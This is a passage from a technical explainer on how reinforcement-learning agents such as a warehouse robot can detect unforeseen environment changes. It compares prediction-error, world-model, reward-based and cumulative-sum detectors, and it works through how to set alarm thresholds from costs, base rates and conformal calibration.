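z = (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> ‖ŝ<sup>(m)</sup> − s̄‖²

Where training data are plentiful, they constrain the models to make similar predictions. Elsewhere, the models extrapolate in different ways. For braking on dry concrete with an ordinary load, five models might predict 1.39, 1.40, 1.40, 1.40 and 1.41 metres per second, a variance of 0.00004. For a load three times heavier than any in training, they might predict 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9, a variance of 0.08, which is 2,000 times as large. The robot can compute the variance before it brakes and, if it is high, slow down in good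 time.

But the formula for disagreement does not include the actual next state. On the wet floor, the state and the action are both familiar, so all five models predict a speed of about 1.4 and the score is close to zero. It remains close to zero even when the robot's actual speed is 1.7. Haider and colleagues found that disagreement did consistently worse than prediction error. On the cart and pole, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.96 for prediction error. They suspect that the models often make the same mistake with the same confidence.

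### Error in predicting the next state

Comparing the prediction with the outcome solves this problem, but a large error can mean either that the transition is new or that it is familiar but hard to predict. Suppose the aisle has a metal plate in the floor, and in training, braking on it left the robot at anything from 1.3 to 1.7 metres per second, depending on the dust. A model that always predicts 1.5 will be wrong by up to 0.2, four times the threshold of 0.05, even though the robot crosses the plate every day. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric because it comes from chance in the environment, and more data won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so it shrinks as the agent learns more.

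The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues deals with both. Each of its five networks predicts a Gaussian distribution for every feature of the next state, with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single value. In training, the networks minimise

log σ² / 2 + (s′ − μ)² / 2σ²

where s′ is the actual next value. A network pays through the second term if it predicts too narrow a spread and through the first if it predicts too wide a one, so it learns to give the metal plate a wide distribution and plain concrete a narrow one.

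When the robot acts, PEDM draws 200 samples from each network's distribution, 1,000 in all. It computes the mean squared error of each sample over the features of the state, and the score is the smallest of these errors:

z = min<sub>m,k</sub> (1/d) ‖s′ − ŝ<sup>(m,k)</sup>‖²

Here k indexes the samples from model m, and d is the number of features. Haider and colleagues take the minimum because one correct prediction is enough to count a transition as familiar. The minimum also worked better in their tests than the mean, median or maximum. On the metal plate, some samples fall close to whatever speed the robot reaches, so the score is near zero. On wet concrete, the networks predict 1.4 with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.02. Even the closest sample is about 1.46, so its squared error from the actual 1.7 is about 0.06, far above the errors on dry concrete.

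Taking the minimum can cause the gate to miss a real change. If the metal plate gets wet and the robot's speed after braking is 1.75, a few of the 1,000 samples will still be close to that value, so the gate doesn't detect the water. Scarce data have the same effect, because when the five networks disagree, their samples scatter and one is more likely to land near the outcome by chance. Disagreement and PEDM therefore tend to be sensitive in different situations. Haider and colleagues also concede that with enough samples the minimum would approach zero even for new transitions. The gate's sensitivity thus depends partly on the number of samples.

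The likelihood of the actual outcome under the predicted distributions was a worse score in their tests than a minimum over samples, most clearly in a running task where the state has 23 features. With that many features, tiny errors can make familiar transitions look very unlikely. If each of 23 independent features is off by one standard deviation, which is ordinary, the density is about 100,000 times lower than at the peak.

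### A small car with socks on its wheels

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) tested a situation much like the wet floor on a real one-tenth-scale model car. They trained the car to drive round a track as fast as it could without touching the walls, then put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes slipped and spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%.

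Its novelty score was the average error of predictions up to 15 steps ahead, taken over all the features of the state. This score hardly changed, because averaging hid a sharp rise in the error for how fast the car was turning. If one feature out of 20 has ten times its normal error and the rest are unchanged, the average goes up by only 45%. A single number per step makes it easy to set a threshold, but a gate that checked each feature separately would have had a much clearer signal here. It would also have had more chances to raise a false alarm.

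### Comparing a world model's predictions with and without the image

The car's predictions came from a world model, a neural network that learns how an environment behaves so that the agent can practise inside the model. Zollicoffer and colleagues use DreamerV2, another version of the same software, to build a gate that requires no hand-set threshold.

DreamerV2 condenses what has happened so far into a history h. At each step it also describes the current situation by a latent state ℓ, a code made up of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. It can estimate ℓ from the history alone, which amounts to a prediction, or from the history together with the new camera image o. To get two further estimates, Zollicoffer and colleagues replace the history with an empty one, h₀. This leaves four distributions:

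- p(ℓ | h, o), the full estimate from history and image
- p(ℓ | h), the prediction from history alone
- p(ℓ | h₀, o), the estimate from the image alone
- p(ℓ | h₀), a blank guess from neither

They compare them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when P and Q are the same and otherwise positive. If F stands for the full estimate, the gate treats the situation as familiar as long as

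KL[F ‖ p(ℓ | h)] ≤ KL[F ‖ p(ℓ | h₀)] − KL[F ‖ p(ℓ | h₀, o)]

The left side is the surprise, or how much the image changes the model's prediction. The right side is large when an estimate from the image alone is much closer to the full estimate than a blank guess is. In a familiar situation, the history predicts the image well and the image can be interpreted on its own, so the left side is small and the right side is large.

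A new situation can break this inequality by making the history predict the wrong thing, which increases the surprise. The model may also be unable to interpret the image without the history, which makes the right side smaller. If the image alone is a worse guide than a blank guess, the right side is negative. The surprise is a divergence, which is never below zero, so it must then exceed the right side and set off the alarm.

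Suppose the robot's latent state had only four possible values: slowing normally, sliding, standing still and turning. The blank guess would give each a probability of 25%.

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Full estimate | slowing 97%, others 1% each | sliding 97%, others 1% each |
| History alone | slowing 91%, others 3% each | slowing 91%, others 3% each |
| Image alone | slowing 70%, others 10% each | slowing 50%, sliding 30%, others 10% each |
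| Surprise (left side) | 0.03 | 3.30 |
| Bound (right side) | 1.22 − 0.25 = 0.97 | 1.22 − 1.05 = 0.17 |
| Alarm | no | yes |

This works only once the world model predicts well. Early in training, the history predicts little, so the gate treats everything as new. Training then reduces the surprise directly, because DreamerV2 minimises the same divergence as part of its loss. In the unchanged environments, the average surprise ended up below the bound.

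Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in three families of simulated environments, then stopped the learning and changed the environments. In MiniGrid, a grid world, the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, and the changes included lava, a missing door and reversed controls. In four Atari games, cars became invisible, gravity increased or an opponent's appearance changed. In four tasks from DeepMind Control, a set of simulated bodies that balance, stand, walk or run, they added camera noise or altered limbs, friction or joint stiffness. They ran 300 episodes of each changed version.

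They compared the bound with two other detectors, both tuned to perform better. The recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) is an ensemble of dynamics models that adds up its prediction errors over time. The pixel comparison uses DreamerV2 to draw the scene twice, once from its prediction and once from the full estimate, and measures how much the two pictures differ.

The bound's false-positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment, and the pixel comparison's was mostly at or below 1% too. RIQN's rate averaged 28% in DeepMind Control and 31% in Atari, and reached 52% in MiniGrid, so many of its quick detections are weak evidence of a change. Even a 1% rate could give the warehouse robot a false alarm every ten seconds if the rate applies to single steps.

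Delays varied much more. They count from the moment when the agent could first have noticed the change, so a broken door counts only once the agent tries to open it. In MiniGrid, the bound detected lava, a missing door, reversed controls and sudden jumps to another place within 0.12 steps on average. A selection from the other environments gives a more mixed picture:

| Change | Bound: delay in steps (AUROC) | Pixel comparison | RIQN |
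|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | at most 0.01 (at least 0.99) | 2.3 (at least 0.99) | 2.9 (0.94) |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 (0.71) | 22.5 (0.61) | 347.5 (0.51) |
| SeaQuest: gravity increases | 45.8 (0.95) | 24.1 (0.88) | 157.3 (0.39) |
| Walker: large rise in friction | 5.9 (at least 0.99) | 2.0 (0.96) | 13.6 (0.72) |
| Humanoid: smaller rise in friction | 59.8 (0.75) | 17.3 (0.85) | 53.1 (0.55) |
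| Quadruped: much stiffer joints | 112.9 (0.51) | 52.9 (0.42) | 103.0 (0.49) |

The bound does best when the change is easy to see. The friction tests are the closest match to the wet floor, although friction rose in them instead of falling. In those tests, the simple pixel comparison always detected the change sooner. For the robot, a delay of 59.8 steps would be about six seconds, long after it had hit the rack. With the stiff joints, all three scores were at chance or below, so a different threshold would not have helped.

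### Does the bound do without a threshold?

Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that choosing a threshold requires some idea of what changes to expect, which an agent can't have when the changes are unforeseen. This is a fair criticism of the detectors that rival theirs, but an engineer can also set a threshold from familiar data alone, as Haider and colleagues do.

The bound also contains a threshold, because the alarm goes off when the left side minus the right side is above zero. An engineer could lower the threshold to −0.5 to get more alarms or raise it to +0.5 to get fewer. Zero is convenient because it comes from the formula, but it doesn't reflect how harmful a crash or a needless halt would be. A warehouse operator who would accept twice as many false alarms to detect water sooner can't act on that preference while the threshold stays at zero.

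The results suggest that zero is sometimes the wrong setting. In SeaQuest, the surprise separated normal from increased gravity with an AUROC of 0.95, yet the alarm came 45.8 steps late on average. The surprise probably contained enough information to trigger an earlier alarm, but the fixed bound didn't use it. It is unclear how much earlier the alarm could have come, because the AUROC covers the whole period after the change, including steps when gravity had already grown strong.

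The bound follows from theory only if the model has learned its environment perfectly and the image adds information on average. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence doesn't behave like an ordinary distance, so the inequality can fail even when nothing has changed. The values also depend on how the world model was trained, including how heavily the divergence was weighted. Switching to a world model of a different design, a transformer called IRIS, raised the delays in Freeway from almost nothing to between 3 and 13 steps.

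The bound also can't distinguish a change in the world from something the agent has never seen. In one MiniGrid test, the agent had always gone through the door from left to right, so it had never seen the back of the door. When it later did, the gate treated the view as new, although the door hadn't changed. The experimenters wanted alarms only for a goal they had disabled, and by that standard the gate was right 49% of the time. After they trained the agent from both sides of the door, it was right 91% of the time. The alarm at the door was a mistake if the gate is meant to detect changes in the world, but not if it is meant to detect situations the policy hasn't practiced.

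### Falling reward

All these scores measure whether the world looks or behaves differently, which is only indirect evidence of whether the policy still works. An agent that receives rewards while it is working can use them to check the policy directly. It needs no model of the environment, it can ignore posters that don't affect its driving, and it will notice that a delivery point has moved when the reward for the old one stops.

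The obvious test compares the average reward with the average from training. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, show that this wastes much of the evidence, because rewards vary far more at some steps of an episode than at others. Their main test weights them:

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

An agent can measure a weighted sum of its rewards, with weights based on the covariance matrix of rewards in familiar episodes. Steps with steady rewards get a large weight, and steps with erratic rewards get a small one. An alarm goes off when the sum is too low.

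Suppose a trip has two independent parts, and the reward has a standard deviation of 1 while cruising and 10 while docking. A wet floor lowers the robot's reward by one point in each part. The plain total falls by 2, which is hard to detect because the total normally varies by about 10. With weights of 1 for cruising and 0.01 for docking, the weighted total falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1, so the drop is five times as large relative to the noise.

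Greenberg and Mannor tried this on three simulated control tasks. In one, where the agent keeps a pendulum upright, the variance of the reward differed between steps by up to five orders of magnitude. When they tripled the penalty for moving the pendulum, a test on the plain average did not detect the change, while the weighted tests detected increased penalties in every run, usually within a few episodes. Weighting can also hide a decline. With a longer pendulum, the heavily weighted rewards rose slightly while others fell, so the main test missed the decline. Running a weighted test alongside two standard ones solved this problem and lost little sensitivity elsewhere.

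The main objection is that the reward may fall too late. Greenberg and Mannor write that most changes should be detected within tens of episodes but critical failures within less than one, and they designed their test so it can raise an alarm partway through an episode. That helps only if informative rewards arrive before the harm. The warehouse robot gets its first bad reward on the wet floor when it collides. Zollicoffer and colleagues reject reward as a signal for this reason, and add that even frequent rewards may take time to show a decline. They also warn that a fall in reward may lead the agent to blame the wrong cause.

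Reward can also stay the same when the environment has changed. For example, the robot that always crosses the leaking aisle at walking pace still makes its deliveries. Haider and colleagues note that, in theory, even a drastic change might not affect reward.

The model car shows that reward isn't always the slower signal. When Domberg and Schildbach moved the car from simulation to a real track, the prediction error surged at once and the reward fell soon after. The car earned reward for its speed at every step, so losing grip reduced its reward immediately. With the socks, the reward dropped clearly while the averaged prediction error barely changed. Their gate uses the world model to predict rewards as well as observations, and raises an alarm if either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average.

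## Where should the threshold be set, and how long should the agent watch?

A threshold of three standard deviations, as on the model car, is a common convention, but it doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A robot that carries cushions and one that carries glass could use the same score and the same threshold, although a late reaction would do much more damage with the glass. To account for this, an engineer has to start with the harm that mistakes would do and derive the threshold from it.

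### The cost rule

Let F be the loss from false familiarity, which is how much worse the outcome is when the robot reuses its policy in a new situation than when it raises an alarm there. Let N be the loss from false novelty, which is how much worse the outcome is when the robot raises an alarm in a familiar situation than when it carries on. Both are differences between two outcomes because even a correct alarm has a downside, such as a crate delivered late because the robot stopped for water.

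Suppose the evidence gives a probability q that the situation is new. Reusing the policy then has an expected excess cost of qF, and raising an alarm has one of (1 − q)N. The alarm is cheaper when qF > (1 − q)N, which rearranges to

q > N / (N + F)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the robot should raise an alarm when novelty is more likely than not. If a collision is as bad as 200 needless halts, so that F = 200 and N = 1, the limit is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the robot should halt even when it is 99% sure that the floor is dry.

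This reasoning goes back to machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) weighted each decision by its consequences and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The machine could also reject a character instead of guessing. In the simplest version of Chow's rule, a wrong reading has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the machine rejects a character unless its best guess has a probability above 1 − c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the best guess needs a probability above 80%.

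Chow's machine chooses among a known set of characters. If a smudge could be an O or a Q, the machine has a probability for each and can reject the input when neither is high enough. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call this ambiguity rejection. They distinguish it from novelty rejection, in which the input is too unlike the training examples for the model to be trusted. A novelty gate needs novelty rejection, so its cost rule has to include inputs from outside the training distribution.

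### How much evidence is enough?

The probability q depends on what the robot measures and also on how often new situations occur. Let b be the base rate, the share of situations that are new. Let p<sub>new</sub>(x) be the probability density of measurement x in new situations and p<sub>fam</sub>(x) its density in familiar ones. By Bayes' theorem, the cost rule then becomes

p<sub>new</sub>(x) / p<sub>fam</sub>(x) > (N / F) × (1 − b) / b

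The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the measurement is if the situation is new than if it is familiar. If one trip in 1,000 is new, the right side is 999/200, or about 5. Suppose the robot's speed prediction is off by 0.04 metres per second, and errors of about that size occur in 50% of brakings on a damp floor and 2% on a dry one. The ratio is 25, so the robot should raise an alarm. If only one trip in 100,000 were new, the ratio would have to exceed 500, and the robot should ignore the same reading.

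When novelty is common, the rule can require the agent to raise an alarm even when it has seen no sign of novelty. After a night of heavy rain, perhaps one trip in 20 crosses water. The right side is then 19/200, or about 0.1, so the robot should raise an alarm unless the evidence favours a dry floor by more than ten to one. Waymo's weather limits after the San Antonio flood follow the same logic, since they keep cars off certain roads before any car has detected water.

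Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a more general rule for classifiers, in which N varies from place to place. N is the loss from rejecting a familiar input minus the expected loss from carrying on. Suppose a halt counts as a loss of 1, and the robot's scrapes in a narrow aisle average a loss of 0.6 per trip. N is then only 0.4 in that aisle, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 2 instead of 5. If the average loss from scrapes is more than 1, the robot should stop even when it is certain that nothing has changed. An alarm for that reason is an ambiguity rejection, and retraining the robot for a new environment would be the wrong response.

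Two of the quantities in the rule are hard to obtain. There is no representative sample of unforeseen situations, so p<sub>new</sub> is at best a guess. The costs are often in different units, as Franc and colleagues point out, and a warehouse manager may not want to equate an injury to a worker with some number of late crates. They propose an alternative that requires neither the costs nor p<sub>new</sub>, in which the engineer sets a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of novel ones, and minimises errors within those limits. But an engineer who insists on detecting 95% of novel cases instead of 80% is still implicitly deciding how many false alarms the extra detections are worth.

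*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Likewise, if a gate's score is less reliable for heavy loads, it could use one threshold for heavy loads and another for light ones, though this would leave less data to calibrate each threshold.

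### Two detectors and 100,000 episodes

Suppose a robot runs 100,000 episodes, of which 100 are new and 99,900 are familiar. One detector catches 95% of the new episodes and raises a false alarm on 5% of the familiar ones. A second catches only 80% of the new episodes but raises a false alarm on just 0.5% of the familiar ones.

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes caught | 95 | 80 |
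| New episodes missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Cost if F = 200, N = 1 | 5,995 | about 4,500 |
| Cost if F = 300, N = 1 | 6,495 | about 6,500 |
| Cost if F = 1,000, N = 1 | 9,995 | about 20,500 |

At F = 200, either detector is far better than none, since missing all 100 new episodes would give a loss of 20,000. The second detector has the lower total loss, although it misses four times as many new episodes as the first. The first catches 15 more but raises about 4,500 more false alarms, or 300 for each extra catch. It is therefore the better choice only if a missed episode does more harm than about 300 needless halts (F > 300).

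The ranking of the detectors also depends on the base rate. If one episode in 100 is new, the first detector catches 150 more new episodes than the second, with about the same number of extra false alarms as before, or roughly 30 per additional catch. At F = 200, its cost is then much lower, at 14,950 against about 40,500. Two warehouses with the same robots, crates and racks should therefore use different thresholds if one has leaking pipes and the other has a sound roof.

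When one episode in 1,000 is new, only one in 54 of the first detector's alarms is correct, compared with one in seven for the second. For half of the first detector's alarms to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found the same problem in programs that detect computer intrusions. He argues that because intrusions are rare, the false-positive rate limits how useful such a program can be, and that the rate needed may be lower than anyone can achieve.

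But alarms can be worth raising even when fewer than half are correct. At F = 200, a 1% chance of being correct is enough. Axelsson's concern becomes decisive when people have to deal with the alarms, because N then rises with the number of alarms instead of staying constant. The 200th false alarm of the day does more harm than the first if workers have stopped checking alarms or if a queue has formed, as it did for the remote workers during the San Francisco blackout.

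One remedy is to limit the number of alarms. The rejection rule in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) depends on this limit, the cost of a missed outlier, and the share of familiar inputs. If the warehouse has staff to check only 1,000 alarms in 100,000 trips, the first detector cannot keep its current threshold, which produces 5,090 alarms, no matter how large F is.

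### What a fixed detection rate leaves out

Researchers often compare detectors by their false-positive rate when each one catches 95% of novel cases. Suppose lowering the second detector's threshold enough to catch 95% raises its false-positive rate to 12%. A table of results would show 12% for the second detector and 5% for the first, so a reader would choose the first, even though the second is better at F = 200 with its original threshold. Comparing detectors at a fixed detection rate is fair only for users whose losses from misses and false alarms make that rate the best one. Other users need the whole curve of true-positive against false-positive rates, or at least several points on it.

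FPR@95, the usual name for this measure, also has two meanings. Mittag and colleagues fix the detection rate at 95%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, instead sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that researchers report both under the same name, sometimes without specifying which one they mean.

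AUROC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but a detector with a higher AUROC can still do worse in use. Franc and colleagues compared several detectors on artificial data, requiring each to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. The classifier was wrong on 15.7% of the familiar inputs accepted by a detector with an AUROC of 0.88, but on only 14.3% of those accepted by one with an AUROC of 0.86. The lowest error, 13.3%, came from combining a novelty score with a score for the classifier's own risk of error, as in their decision rule.

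AUROC also doesn't show how precisely the engineer has to set the threshold. Suppose dry brakings never score above 0.05. The AUROC is 1 whether wet ones always score above 0.06 or always score above 0.30. In the first case a threshold of 0.07 may miss some wet floors, while in the second any threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 works. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that captures this difference. They plot both error rates against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1, and average the areas under the two curves. Zero is perfect, and a detector that can't separate the cases gets 0.5. The average gives both kinds of error equal weight, which is seldom right for a robot, so they recommend reporting the two areas separately as well.

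### Thresholds from familiar data alone

Engineers lack examples of situations they didn't foresee, so many set the threshold using only scores from familiar cases. The simplest way is to choose a quantile. If 95% of familiar scores are below 0.03, a threshold of 0.03 should produce false alarms on about 5% of familiar cases. The scores have to come from calibration data because a model usually makes smaller errors on data it trained on, so a threshold based on training errors would be too low and the gate would raise more false alarms than intended.

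Choosing a quantile fixes the false-alarm rate, but the designer still has to decide which rate to accept. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses quantiles to help agents learn from fixed records without trying out actions themselves. A neural network adds noise to an action and then tries to restore it, and the agent treats the action as OOD if the error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the recorded data. On a simulated running robot, a lower threshold worked better when the records covered a narrow range of behaviour, because a higher one let unfamiliar actions through. When the records were more varied, a higher threshold worked better because it rejected fewer familiar actions.

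The strictest rule based on familiar data sets the threshold at the highest calibration score. Mittag and colleagues did this for PEDM, the ensemble that predicts the next state. PEDM separated disturbed from undisturbed lander flights best of the eight detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.874, but it was the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 271.9 steps out of a possible 334. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to the threshold. Many scores rose after the disturbance but didn't reach the highest calibration score until late in the flight. A detector that summarised recent readings had a slightly lower average AUROC, 0.839, but an average delay of 49.2 steps.

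When the threshold is the maximum calibration error, a single unusual case can determine it. If the robot hit a loose cable on one calibration trip and its speed prediction was off by 0.20, the threshold becomes 0.20, four times what it would have been. More calibration data can raise the maximum but never lower it, so an engineer who collects ten times as many trips may end up with a less sensitive gate.

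### Setting the threshold by rank

Split conformal prediction turns the choice of a quantile into a guarantee. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction for classifiers that may decline to answer, and the same idea works for a novelty score. The engineer chooses a tolerated false-positive rate α, computes the scores of n calibration cases and sorts them from smallest to largest. The threshold τ is the score at position

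k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The gate raises an alarm when a new score is above τ. With 99 calibration trips and α = 5%, k is 95, so τ is the 95th smallest score.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It causes an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores, including that of the robot that spends most of its time at the dock and the delivery point.

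The formula gives no usable threshold when there are too few trips. For α = 1% and 50 trips, k is 51, but there are only 50 scores. At this α, the engineer needs at least 99 trips, and with exactly 99, τ is the highest score. The maximum rule is therefore a special case of the conformal rule, with α equal to 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee covers false alarms but not detections. A gate that assigns random scores satisfies it, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it catches only about 5% of new situations. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how much detection can vary at a fixed false-alarm rate. They tested two detectors of unfamiliar images on a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and set each threshold to produce 5% false alarms. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images in one unfamiliar collection, 11.4% in another and 50.9% in a third, which contained pictures of house numbers. SNGP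 missed 14.1%, 5.0% and 5.0% of the images in the same three collections. A warehouse operator who tested only the first collection would choose ODIN, even though it missed more images than SNGP in the other two.

They also tried setting the threshold using another set of unfamiliar images, which they left out of the final test. ODIN then missed only 17.0% of the house numbers, but its false-alarm rate rose to 19.6%. Such images can help an engineer see what a threshold does, but the detector should later be tested on different ones, because a deployed robot doesn't get a threshold tailored to each unfamiliar situation.

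The 5% is an average over situations and over all the calibration samples an engineer might have drawn, so the guarantee does not hold separately for each warehouse or each kind of trip. With 99 calibration trips, the true false-positive rate for a particular sample typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points, and with 999 trips by about 0.7. If 5% of trips involve a heavy load and the gate raises an alarm on all of those trips and no others, it meets the guarantee but never lets the robot carry anything heavy.

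Exchangeability fails when familiar conditions drift, for example when tyres wear down, the policy is updated, or the engineer calibrates the gate in summer but the robot works through the winter. Fresh calibration data can correct for this, but if a floor gets slightly damper every week and the engineer recalibrates every week, the gate may eventually classify the damp floor as familiar.

### Why the false-alarm rate should count episodes

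If steps are independent, even a false-positive rate of 1% per step would cause a needless halt in almost every 500-step episode. The probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. To keep that probability at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

Real steps aren't independent, because a bump in the floor or a heavy crate can raise the score for many steps in a row, so false alarms come in clusters. If the score were too high on every step of one trip in 100 and on no other trips, the false-alarm rate would be 1% per step and also 1% per episode. If the false alarms were spread over more trips, the same rate per step could give nearly any rate per episode from 1% upwards, so an engineer can't work out the rate per episode from the rate per step alone.

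Dependence between steps also undermines the conformal guarantee. A set of 5,000 scores may come from only ten trips of 500 steps, perhaps all with light loads. The engineer can instead give each trip one score, such as the highest of its steps, and apply the rank formula to trips. With 199 calibration trips and α = 5%, τ is the 190th smallest of these maxima, and the gate raises an alarm on at most 5% of familiar trips. This requires the trips to be exchangeable. Calibrating on short trips and deploying on long ones violates that condition, because long trips have more chances to exceed τ.

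If the score is naturally high at one stage of the trip, such as docking, most of the maxima come from that stage. A single threshold set from them is then too high to detect trouble in the aisle. Some robot monitors therefore use a conformal limit that varies over the course of a task.

### Adding up weak evidence

If acting on every alarm is too expensive and ignoring alarms is dangerous, the agent can wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes this middle course for computer security, and proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms. The usual statistical tool is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which Mittag and colleagues credit to a 1954 paper by Page:

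g<sub>t</sub> = max(0, g<sub>t−1</sub> + e<sub>t</sub> − ν − k)

Here e<sub>t</sub> is the reading at step t and ν is its average in familiar conditions. At every step, the procedure subtracts the slack k, which is unrelated to the rank in the conformal formula. It raises an alarm when g exceeds a level h.

Suppose e is the robot's actual speed minus its predicted speed, in centimetres per second, and averages zero on a dry floor. The engineer sets k = 2 and h = 8, and the floor becomes damp at step 6:

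| Step | Floor | Error e | Sum g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | dry | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | dry | +3 | 1 |
| 4 | dry | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | dry | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | damp | +4 | 2 |
| 7 | damp | +4 | 4 |
| 8 | damp | +3 | 5 |
| 9 | damp | +4 | 7 |
| 10 | damp | +4 | 9: alarm |

No single error reaches 5 centimetres per second, the threshold for one step, yet the sum triggers an alarm on the fifth damp reading. The slack pulls the sum back towards zero on a dry floor, so random errors rarely build up. It also determines how large a steady error must be for the sum to grow. A steady error of 4 adds 2 per step, but with k = 4 it would add nothing, and the gate would never detect it. The zero in the formula prevents a long dry spell from delaying the detection of a later change. Without it, the sum would fall by 2 per step on average, reaching about −200 after 100 dry steps, and would then take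 more than 100 damp steps to return to zero.

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The figures below come from a standard approximation that assumes errors on a dry floor are independent and Gaussian. They are for a slack of half a standard deviation and a change that raises the average error by one standard deviation. The penalties are totals over 100,000 steps in which the floor changes ten times, with each false alarm counted as 1.

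| Level h, in standard deviations | Steps between false alarms | Steps to detect the change | Cost if each late step costs 1 | Cost if each late step costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 340 | about 8 | about 370 | about 1,900 |
| 5 | about 930 | about 10 | about 210 | about 2,100 |
| 8 | about 19,000 | about 16 | about 165 | about 3,200 |

Doubling the threshold h from 4 to 8 roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms more than 50 times as rare. A higher threshold is therefore worthwhile when a late step does little harm. When each late step adds a loss of 20, the lowest of the three thresholds gives the smallest total loss, even though it produces a false alarm every 34 seconds at ten steps a second.

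A threshold on single readings that also gave a false alarm every 930 steps would take about 52 steps to detect the same change, while the cumulative sum takes 10. For a change of four standard deviations, the single-reading threshold would be slightly faster, taking little more than one step instead of about two. An engineer can run both and sound an alarm when either detects a change, but must then raise both thresholds a little to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

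The cumulative sum did badly in the lander tests of Mittag and colleagues. Its average AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance, and it wasn't the best detector even for gradual drift, which it should be good at detecting. One possible reason is that the formula compares every step with the same average ν. On undisturbed flights, its score tended to be higher on late steps than on early ones. If readings normally rise during a flight, the sum grows even when there is no fault, so ν should depend on the stage of the flight.

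### Windows and repeated violations

A smoothing window, which averages the last w scores, is easier to understand than a cumulative sum. Averaging ten independent errors reduces their random variation to about a third, so the engineer can lower the robot's threshold from 5 to about 1.6 centimetres per second. If the floor then becomes damp and each error is 4, the average rises by 0.4 per step and passes 1.6 on the fifth step. A window of 100 steps allows a threshold of 0.5 but takes 13 steps to detect the same damp floor. However, it can detect a steady error of 1 after 51 steps, while the ten-step window would miss that error.

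An even simpler test is to wait for two violations in a row. The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) learns explicit rules about a grid world, such as which key opens a door. It treats the world as changed when the same rule fails twice in succession, or when predictions keep failing in the same state.

If 1% of familiar steps violate a prediction by chance, independently of one another, two violations in a row happen about once in 10,000 steps. Waiting for two in a row before raising an alarm therefore cuts the probability of a false alarm in a 500-step episode from 99% to about 5%. The added delay is small if a real change causes a violation on nearly every step. If it causes one on 90% of steps, the average wait rises from 1.1 steps to 2.3. At 30%, the wait rises from about 3 steps to 14, because the violations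 seldom come in pairs. The rule also gives little protection against a sensor fault that lasts for several steps, since the fault produces consecutive violations.

Balloch and colleagues' agent counts successive uses of a rule instead of successive steps. If the lock on a door changes, the agent has to try the old key twice before it detects the change, and many steps may pass between the two attempts.

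### When there is no time to wait

In another of their tests, lava that was harmless during training becomes deadly. An agent that waits for the rule about lava to fail twice loses two episodes before it raises an alarm. That is acceptable in a simulation, but a real robot may not get a second attempt.

The warehouse robot has the same difficulty at the rack. It starts to brake half a metre away and needs 0.68 metres to stop on the wet floor, so even an alarm at the first step of braking comes too late. No threshold on its prediction error can prevent that collision, because the robot has no evidence until it brakes. It could get the evidence earlier by braking lightly two metres from the rack. At 2 metres per second, it then has 1.32 metres, or 0.66 seconds, before it must brake fully. That is enough time for six readings, just above the five that the cumulative sum above needed.

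Slowing down gives the robot more time to take readings. At 1 metre per second, it needs only 0.17 metres to stop on the wet floor, so the same two metres allow 18 readings. Slowing down is also less disruptive than halting. If it is a tenth as disruptive as a needless halt and prevents the same collision, the cost rule gives a limit of about 0.05% instead of 0.5%. The robot can therefore slow down on very weak evidence and keep a stricter test for stopping.

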